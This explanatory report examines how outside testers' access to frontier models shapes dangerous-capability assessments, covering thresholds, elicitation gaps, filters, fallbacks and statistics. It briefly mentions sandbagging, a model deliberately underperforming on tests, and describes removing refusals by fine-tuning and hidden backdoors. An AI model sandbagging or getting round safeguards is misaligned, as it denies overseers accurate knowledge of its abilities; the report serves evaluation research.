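# Model access and the strength of outside dangerous-capability assessments

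## What outside testers are asked to establish, and the kinds of access they get

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an AI model can give serious help with an attack, most often a biological or cyber attack. Developers run these assessments on their own most advanced models. Outside testers include government institutes, academic groups, and non-profit organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks. How much outside testers can establish depends on their access. Testers who have a model's trained parameters (its weights) on their own machines can remove its safeguards and train it further, while those who use the developer's public service see only what the safeguards let through.

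### Capability thresholds

Most of these tests bear on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator demands stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets a typical one. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the same person could manage with unlimited use of the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a good search would have found that year does not qualify. The model need not help anyone invent a new pathogen, because the threshold concerns known threats.

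The level above High is "Critical". A model reaches it in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human help. In cybersecurity, High covers automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human guidance. OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

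The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observed in an issue brief that other companies' published biology thresholds differ only slightly, and that all concern significant help to people with limited scientific expertise. Outsiders can therefore assess a model against this common threshold even if its developer has published none.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. By that July, it was treating ChatGPT agent, a model that browses and runs code for its user, as High in biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the first Critical designation in September 2026, for Astra's cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, High in biology and chemistry and Critical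 in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

An outside tester can end up supporting either an above-threshold claim, that the model has the dangerous ability, or a below-threshold claim, that it lacks the ability even when someone competent has pushed hard to bring it out. Either claim is harder to settle than a threshold's wording suggests, partly because terms such as "meaningful" have no number attached. The expert panel behind the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. In biology, someone with good answers from a model must still make the weapon, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* points out that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier,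 though not an absolute one.

### Why outsiders test at all

Some frontier models are released with no published finding on any threshold. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, relays from Reuters a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, and nine of those results were out by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813, though the companies may have tested those models privately.

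The percentage in the headline is a poor guide to how many threshold findings are missing. The count goes back to 2021, so it includes models far too weak to come near a threshold, and a published "safety result" may have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The developers' own rules are better evidence. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so outsiders have no declared threshold to check those companies against. Companies outside China have gaps too. The institute gave the French company Mistral the same advice to publish a framework, and the American company xAI has thresholds but no procedure that links crossing one to a release decision.

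In other cases a finding exists, but outsiders have to take it on trust. OpenAI itself rated Astra as Critical. Anyone who thinks such a rating is too high or too low cannot rerun the tests on the version OpenAI used unless the company gives them access. Documentation may also be missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

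Bringing in outsiders does not automatically fix this. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) welcomed the growing number of evaluations but judged that their validity was weak and that the external reviewers were not truly independent. In the July 2026 edition, no company scored above C+ for risk assessment.

### Safeguards and versions of a model

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (which lets programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers).

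Refusals and live filters can both keep a tester from seeing what a model can do. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to help, a behavior learned in training and stored in the weights. A live filter is a separate classifier that runs while people use the model and blocks or reroutes requests and answers. The developer can switch off a live filter without changing the model, but avoiding refusals requires either fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on chosen data, or a version that never learned to refuse. The result of either is called a helpful-only model. Testers may also receive a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training, which may differ from the public version.

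SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it is useful to test refusals and live filters separately. SecureBio tested one checkpoint in several configurations: with the full production safeguards, with the biology filters off, and in a "railfree" version with neither filters nor refusals. One test measured whether the model would help someone get around the screening of DNA orders. With production safeguards on, live filters blocked every request. With the filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1 per cent of them. A tester using the public service would have seen every request blocked, but could not have known that the filters accounted for nearly all the blocking. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without filters.

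A person who downloads an open-weight model runs it without the developer's live filters. The model's refusals come with the weights, but further training may remove them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI's further training of gpt-oss cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. In their view, a key flaw in earlier assessments of open-weight models was that testers examined only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

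### A scale for access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside testers get into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Descriptions of outside tests often call all three "access".

There are three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. It can also include helpful-only versions, checkpoints and the ability to turn filters off, because none of these reveals the model's internals. Grey-box access adds limited information about the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each piece of its answer, and lets the tester fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access also lets the tester see all of the model's internal activity, alter it, and train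 the model towards an objective the tester has designed. Below these three levels is no access before release, which means outsiders get the commercial product when everyone else does.

Access to information covers training data, how the developer has set the model up for use, its internal test results, and its safeguards. For gpt-oss, for example, Wallace and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Anyone testing the model for biological risk would want to know this and would struggle to work it out from the weights. How the developer equips a model with tools also matters, since the same model can perform very differently with different software around it.

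Testers can do less with their access when they have little time. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build their own tools or repeat tests that went wrong.

They then combine the three into access levels, which they relate to the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information and at least 20 business days. A tester can question a helpful-only version, filters off, before the public has the model. With the commercial product alone, a useless answer may mean that the model does not know or that a safeguard got in the way.
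- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. A tester can fine-tune the model on data of their own and see whether an ability appears that no prompt had brought out. At AL1 the tester has to take each version as the developer made it.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days. A tester can read the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The AL2 list stops at outputs, their probabilities and the responses of the filters.

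The levels are slightly inconsistent. Charnock and colleagues class view-only access to internal activity as grey-box, for instance, but leave it off their list for AL2. They describe the levels as a starting point, based on public information about what companies provide. It matters more for comparing open and closed models that a tester's level can differ between dimensions, and that a high level in one does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a hidden backdoor (behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off) may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has the entire training dataset.

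### Where the usual arrangements fall

Five situations cover most outside testing.

| Situation | Access to the model | Information | Time before release | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Mostly black-box, safeguards on | What the developer publishes | None | Below AL1 |
| API before release | Black-box, safeguards on | By agreement | By agreement | Part of AL1 |
| API with safeguards off | Black-box, with filters off or a helpful-only version | By agreement | By agreement | AL1, if information and time suffice |
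| Access inside the company | Up to white-box | Up to full internal reports | By agreement | Anywhere up to AL3 |
| Downloaded weights | White-box | What the developer publishes | Usually none | AL3 for the model, often below AL1 for the rest |

Most outside testers have to start with a public API. Safeguards can hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may keep a tester from collecting enough answers for solid statistics. Some developers sell deeper access, such as fine-tuning, to any customer, so public API access is not always purely black-box.

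Testers who get access before release may gain nothing more than an earlier start. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, to allow for capability assessments, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. Whether a partner in such a preview can learn more than a later customer depends on which safeguards are still running. SecureBio had deeper access to GPT-6.2 Astra because it tested the railfree version. Its access to the model reached AL1, but the time it had fell short, with under three weeks between first access and final report.

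Outsiders who work in a developer's offices or on its systems could in principle get everything on the AL3 list while the weights stay on the company's servers. They can also get material that a download of the model would not include, such as transcripts of the developer's own tests. But working inside does not guarantee any particular depth of access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

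Anyone with the hardware and skill can get that depth of access to an open-weight model. Testers need no permission to fine-tune it or inspect its internals, and they can return to exactly the same model a year later. But the download does not include the rest of the AL3 package. The developer may have published nothing about the training data or its own test results, and may never release earlier checkpoints. Testing typically starts on release day, when potential attackers have the same file. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model can still tighten its filters, but Wallace and colleagues point to the lack of meaningful interventions once weights are public. Testing can also take place before an open release. OpenAI ran biology tests on gpt-oss with SecureBio, including on versions it had trained further to maximise the danger, and the results informed the decision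 to release the weights.

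## How a test result supports a claim about a threshold

A capability threshold describes what people could do with a model's help. A test produces a much narrower result, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, so the tester needs an argument that connects the result to the threshold. How much access the tester needs to make that argument depends on whether they want to show that the model is above or below the threshold.

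### Why a failure shows less than a success

A model that breaks into a well-defended test network has the ability to do so, even if the testers prompted it poorly. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the instructions, lacked a tool, run out of attempts or refused. So one valid success can support a claim that the model is above the threshold, while a failure supports a claim that it is below the threshold only if a capable model would probably have passed the same test.

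*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats a success as a lower bound on a model's ability. It argues that a failure sets no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found the most a model can do. Its example is CyberSecEval 2, a standard set of hacking tests. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows in the set, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then ran the same model with different software around it, and the model exploited 71 per cent of them in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

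A model's failure on a test can be stronger evidence than its success. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, imagine a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping someone with laboratory work, so a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, while a higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has it. McCaslin and colleagues want testers to set these score ranges before running the test, so that nobody can fit the interpretation to the result. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, similarly consider a poor score on the public biology benchmarks a good sign but a good score highly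 ambiguous.

These tests are easier than the threshold task, which is why the asymmetry may look reversed here. Passing an easy test proves only that the model can pass that test. Failing one is reassuring, but the tester still has to show that the model was trying and that nothing interfered with its performance.

Tests that the best models still fail are also running out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a staff member of the evaluation group METR, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out the tests Anthropic had used to show that earlier models were below a threshold for automating research. Anthropic then based its finding that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully do the job of an entry-level colleague.

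Biology has reached a similar point. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below the higher threshold but criticises the evidence. Most of that evidence consists of the model's failures in exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons. In one automated design task the model had a budget of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. A capable model might fail such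 a task because its budget was too small, so the failure is weaker evidence of a lack of capability than it seems.

When neither claim has good support, a developer may take precautions because of the uncertainty. Ho and Berg recount that Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. People can easily mistake such a precaution for a finding that the model is dangerous.

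### What a score is made of

The difficulty with failures is easier to see if one breaks an observed score into parts:

*observed score = underlying ability − elicitation gap − losses to refusals and filters ± sampling error*

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can be made to do. The formula counts performance lost to safeguards separately, because a tester may be able to recover it without improving anything else. The formula is a simplification, since a model may refuse a question it would have got wrong anyway.

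Suppose a model can be made to solve 70 per cent of a set of tasks, but clumsy prompting lowers its score by 20 points and refusals lower it by another 25. The tester should then expect a score of about 25 per cent. With 100 tasks, sampling error puts the 95 per cent range at roughly 17 to 33 per cent. With 10,000 tasks, the range narrows to about 24 to 26 per cent, but the expected score is still 45 points too low.

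The same problem affects a run of failures. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, it fails 40 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^40. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.07, so zero successes in 40 tries put a 95 per cent upper limit of about 7 per cent on the success rate. Zero successes in 400 tries would lower the limit to about 0.75 per cent. Both limits apply only to the way the model was asked. If a live filter stops every request, more tries give stronger evidence that the filter works but don't reduce the uncertainty about the model's ability.

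A success rate of 7 per cent is not always low. Even at 5 per cent, an attacker has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 tries, although that helps only if the attacker can tell which answer is right.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed.

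Kaur also finds a case in which a null result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. If the question is how often a model produces harmful output, and the two candidate rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent of answers, zero harmful answers in 520 prompts provide 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. If the question is whether the model can produce the output under any way of asking, Kaur agrees that a reproduced success is strong evidence and a null result is almost none.

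The elicitation gap matters most for models near a threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from July 2025, set its threshold for troubleshooting biological protocols at the level of human experts. It found that frontier models were close to that threshold with little elicitation, and suggested that they might have passed it with more. Experiments have since measured how large such gaps can be. A score alone doesn't show how much elicitation was used or how much higher the score could have been with more, which is why *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests, holds that a capability claim without its elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

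### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a test result should change an assessor's mind. Suppose that, before any test, the assessor puts the chance that a model is above a threshold at 30 per cent. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, meaning that 5 per cent of models below the threshold pass it. It misses 60 per cent of models above the threshold when access is poor and 10 per cent when access is good.

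In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 300 are above the threshold. The poor test misses 180 of the 300 and correctly clears 665 of the other 700. Of the 845 models with a negative result, 180 are above the threshold, or about 21 per cent. The good test misses 30 and also clears 665, so 30 of its 695 negatives are above the threshold, or about 4 per cent. The rest of the table comes from counting positive results in the same way.

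| Test | Chance the model is above the threshold after a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 60% of capable models | 21% | 77% |
| Misses 10% of capable models | 4% | 89% |

The assessor starts with a 30 per cent probability that the model is above the threshold. A positive result from the poor test is already fairly convincing, raising that probability to 77 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the good test, which has better access. A negative result from the poor test barely changes the probability, while one from the good test lowers it to 4 per cent. Better access therefore matters most for claims that a model is below the threshold.

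Whether 4 per cent is low enough depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. Under a rule that Kaur sets out, a regulator who thinks it is 100 times worse should want odds of no more than 1 to 100 that the model is dangerous. Two independent negative results from the good test would meet that standard, but the poor test would need nine. It is hard to see how those nine could be independent, because a filter or missing tool that caused the first miss would probably cause the others too.

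In practice, a test's miss rate has to be measured. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability, to see how often the test detects it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the detection rate. If the model under assessment is sandbagging and the control is not, the test will miss capable models more often than the measured rate suggests.

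### What the claim is about

Two testers can reach opposite findings on the same model and both be right, because their claims may be about different things: the deployed service, the model with its safeguards off, or the model after others have modified it.

The deployed service includes the model, its refusals, its live filters, any rules on who may have an account, and fine-tuning if the developer sells it. A public API is the right access for testing the service, since customers and attackers use the same API. A tester who switched the filters off would overstate how much help the service gives. The tester still has to try as hard as an attacker would, including with jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals). A below-threshold finding holds only until the developer changes the model or the filters.

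A developer can use a claim about the model with its safeguards off to judge how much depends on those safeguards. To support it, the tester needs a helpful-only version with the live filters disabled, such as the railfree GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received. Even tests of that version may not show the model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also weakened the model somewhat. They recommend testing both versions.

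For an open release, the modified model matters most. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, say that developers can assess a closed model as the system they intend to run. They want an open-weight model judged by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Assessors then need the weights, or at least fine-tuning access, and have to consider a range of possible variants. Few people have the skill and hardware to modify the largest models, but once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it.

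It is especially hard to support a claim that an open-weight model is below a threshold, because the claim has to cover future modifications made with tools and training methods that do not exist yet. To address this, *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a large margin of safety. GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019, has such a margin, but a model that falls just short of passing today's dangerous-capability tests does not.

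Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers can in principle rule out misuse if they are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers of a closed model may have an advantage that attackers lack, such as access to a helpful-only version. If the model's weights are open, attackers start with essentially the same access as testers and can keep working after the testers have stopped.

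Comparisons between open and closed models can easily mislead when testers have more access to one than the other. If a tester compares a fine-tuned open-weight model with the public service of a closed one, the open model may look more dangerous even when both have the same underlying ability. The comparison is a fair measure of what the public can use today, but it provides little evidence about which model is more capable or what would happen if someone stole the closed model's weights.

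### How a success can mislead

The worked example kept the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. If the rate were 25 per cent, a positive result from the good test would put the chance that the model is above the threshold at about 61 per cent instead of 89. The chance after a negative result would hardly change. An above-threshold claim therefore depends on the tester ruling out ways to pass the test without having the ability.

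A model trained on a test's questions and answers can repeat them without being able to solve similar problems. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, measures the strength of a correct answer as evidence by dividing the chance that a model with the ability would give it by the chance that a model without the ability would. On a question with four options, a capable model might be right 90 per cent of the time and a guessing one 25 per cent, a ratio of 3.6. If the answer has leaked and a model without the ability is also right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1 and a correct answer is no evidence of the ability. Even outsiders with access to the weights can struggle to rule out a leak if the developer has not disclosed the training data.

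Proxy tests can mislead even when nothing has leaked. Testers use stand-in tasks because they cannot ethically check whether an amateur can build a biological weapon with a model's help, as Google DeepMind explains in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Ho and Berg describe how far these tasks can be from a real attack. One part of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, asks the model to find mistakes planted in published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Such tests also leave out hands-on skill and access to a suitable laboratory. Chemistry tests have the same problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry and warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational weapons capability.

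Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already had, but *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) notes that very large fine-tuning runs can also teach new ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for distinguishing eliciting an ability from teaching one.

A taught ability is a false positive if the claim is that the original model had it. If the claim is about what attackers could train an open-weight model to do, the success is valid as long as they could afford the same training and get the same data. It may still be weak evidence that releasing this model adds danger, since the same data might have taught the ability to an older model that is already public. Running the same training on an older model would help settle that.

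### From scores to a threshold finding

Even with good access and a clean test, someone has to decide which scores count as crossing the threshold. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set out these decisions in unusual detail in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested whether an unreleased frontier model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks.

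The researchers first decided who counted as a non-expert. In biology, participants needed to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in one. The researchers then set the stages that each plan had to cover, from acquiring materials to deployment, and a goal of at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario instead involved obtaining and smuggling material.

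The study had 527 usable red teams in three groups. One group planned with an ordinary search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise its plans on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

The researchers would find "material uplift" only if at least one measure improved by a statistically significant amount, after correction for the number of comparisons. The improvement also had to be at least 10 per cent of the measure's scale and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Strict rules like these reduce false alarms but make the study more likely to miss a modest real effect.

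Gupta and colleagues added other criteria. For example, experts had to rate the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10 per cent of cases, and a plan's estimated chance of success had to exceed a cut-off drawn from historical plots. The model had to meet every criterion for an overall finding of uplift. The table gives the main results, with cut-offs in brackets.

| Domain | Expert-level instruction (10%) | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material uplift |
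|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed | No |

Someone who looked only at the quality of instruction would have placed the model above the threshold in all four domains, but the test for material uplift placed it above in only one. The cut-offs matter too, since the model would have fallen short on instruction in biology if the researchers had chosen 20 per cent instead of 10.

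Two small decisions determined whether the biological estimate for mass casualties exceeded the cut-off of 4 per cent. Technical experts put the chance at 2.6 per cent on average, and experts on terrorism and security put it at 19.6 per cent. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which fell below the cut-off. The midpoint, about 11 per cent, would have exceeded it. The cut-off came from the 4 plots out of 89 that caused ten or more casualties, because none had caused 100, the researchers' own threshold for mass casualties. Had they kept to that threshold, the historical rate would have been zero and any model would have exceeded it. Neither change would have altered the overall finding for biology, because the biological case also failed on delivery and material uplift.

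The choice of baseline could have mattered more. Gupta and colleagues compared the model with internet search, and OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* instead compares Beam with open-weight models and concludes that it adds nothing material to biological-weapons capability. A model could easily exceed the first two baselines and still add nothing beyond what models people can already download provide.

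Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the estimated chances of success are expert judgments about proxies. After the study, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content moderation. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This result supports the claim that the model is below the thresholds with its new safeguards, but it does not show what the model could do if someone removed them.

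## Testing a closed model through its public interface

A test question sent to a closed model's public service passes through several systems before an answer comes back, and the task can fail at any of them. This became a practical problem for many organisations that measure AI models in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters so broad that several of them reported they could not fully evaluate it.

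### The path of a test question

When a tester sends Fable 5 a question about virology, a live filter checks it before it reaches the model. If the filter blocks the question, a tester using the API gets an empty answer labelled "refusal". According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the label normally comes with a category such as "bio" or "cyber". The tester learns that the filter blocked the question, but not whether the model could have answered it.

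If the question passes the filter, the model may answer correctly, answer wrongly or refuse. Only a wrong answer is evidence that the model lacks the ability, and even then the cause may be a poorly written prompt or a missing tool. It is hard to tell whether the model refused or the filter blocked the question, because the API labels both "refusal". Anthropic tells developers to check the category to see which filter acted, but the category is sometimes blank.

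Filters can also interrupt the model while it is writing, so the tester may see only the beginning of an answer, which Anthropic advises developers to discard. This fragment shows that the model started to answer, but not that the full answer would have been correct.

The service may also pass a blocked question to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls fallback. At launch, Fable 5's fallback was Claude Opus 4.8. The tester gets a complete answer, but any mistakes in it are Opus 4.8's. If the filter is triggered while the answer is streaming, the weaker model continues from the text Fable 5 has already written. Later questions in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, including harmless ones that Fable 5 would have answered. The API notes this in its usage record but not in the answer itself.

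*Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a blocked task typically scores zero, just like a task the model attempted and failed. A tester who looks only at scores will therefore miss most blocks. The software can stop with an error when a block occurs, but only if the tester turns that setting on.

### What Anthropic restricted, and why

Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026 in two forms with the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only a small group of vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model).

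Anthropic argued in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the model could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere, and that a researcher and someone planning an attack might ask the same question. It preferred to release the model early with overly broad filters. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, the company wrote that waiting for precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It chose to block almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

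By Anthropic's count, the filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure covers ordinary customers, few of whom ask about pathogens or software exploits. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, says that Vals AI, which runs benchmarks, reported that nearly 100 per cent of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

Testers got different results from a blocked question depending on how they accessed the model. Through the API, they got no answer unless they had asked for fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which some evaluators used to run their tests, the service switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent probe by seconds0,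 also ran its questions through Claude Code but got error messages instead of answers from Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that left no trace in any log. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, copied the original description from the model's system card before Anthropic replaced it. If a request appeared aimed at building frontier language models, Fable 5 would respond less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The methods included changing the user's prompt and altering the model's internal activity as it ran. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

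According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the company worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it hid the restriction for a separate reason. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, the company said, could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests.

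The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a wider worry that the restrictions, and above all the secrecy, would obstruct academic research. A day after launch, Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. It apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restrictions.

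For a capability test, hidden degradation is worse than a block. A tester who measured Fable 5's ability to automate AI research under the original safeguard could have recorded poor work from a model capable of better, with no way to tell which tasks the safeguard had affected and which the model had failed on its own. The result would have resembled sandbagging, except that the developer had caused it. The low share of affected traffic does little to reduce this problem, because a test of AI research consists of the requests that the safeguard was built to catch.

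### Scoring the blocked tasks

When blocks are visible, the tester still has to decide how to score them. In a hypothetical test of 200 tasks, the filters block 80 and the model gets 84 of the other 120 right. The model scores 42% if blocked tasks count as failures and 70% if they are excluded.

| Treatment of the 80 blocked tasks | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 84 of 200 | 42% |
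| Leave them out | 84 of 120 | 70% |
| Let a weaker model answer them; it gets 40 right | 124 of 200 | 62% |
| Assume the model would have got them all right | 164 of 200 | 82% |

Without the filters, the model could have scored anywhere from 42 to 82 per cent under the same test conditions. If the threshold is 60 per cent, the test cannot show whether the model would have reached it. Reaching it would take 120 correct answers, including at least 36 of the 80 blocked tasks, and the test provides no evidence of how the model would have done on those tasks.

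More generally, if the filters block a share *b* of the tasks and the model gets a share *a* of the rest right, the true score lies between *a*(1 − *b*) and *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*. The width of this range is *b*, however many tasks the test has. If the model gets 70 per cent of the unblocked tasks right, a tester can show that it is above the 60 per cent threshold only if the filters blocked fewer than about one task in seven.

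Of the 124 correct answers behind the 62 per cent score, 40 came from the weaker model. They are useful only if we assume that the stronger model would have got at least as many of the blocked tasks right. This assumption is often reasonable, and it raises the bottom of the stronger model's range from 42 to 62 per cent, which supports an above-threshold claim. A below-threshold claim depends on the top of the range, which the assumption doesn't change.

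Evaluators of Fable 5 had to choose between what *The Batch* calls a "pure" evaluation, which tries to isolate the model, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, included the fallback answers. Roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8, and the blended score put Fable 5 first. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall Vals index barely differed between the two, at 75.14 and 74.92 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5 from 93.18 per cent and second place to 55.56 per cent and 94th place.

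Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards, scored 94.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's own test. Counting refusals as failures had therefore understated the model's ability by almost 39 points. The blended score was much closer, but only because Opus 4.8 is also good at these questions.

Blending can also hide a difference between the models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 88 per cent for Mythos 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8, a gap of 5.3 points. Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in about a fifth of its attempts, scored 84.3. Anyone comparing the two public models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, would have seen a gap of 1.6 points, less than a third as large.

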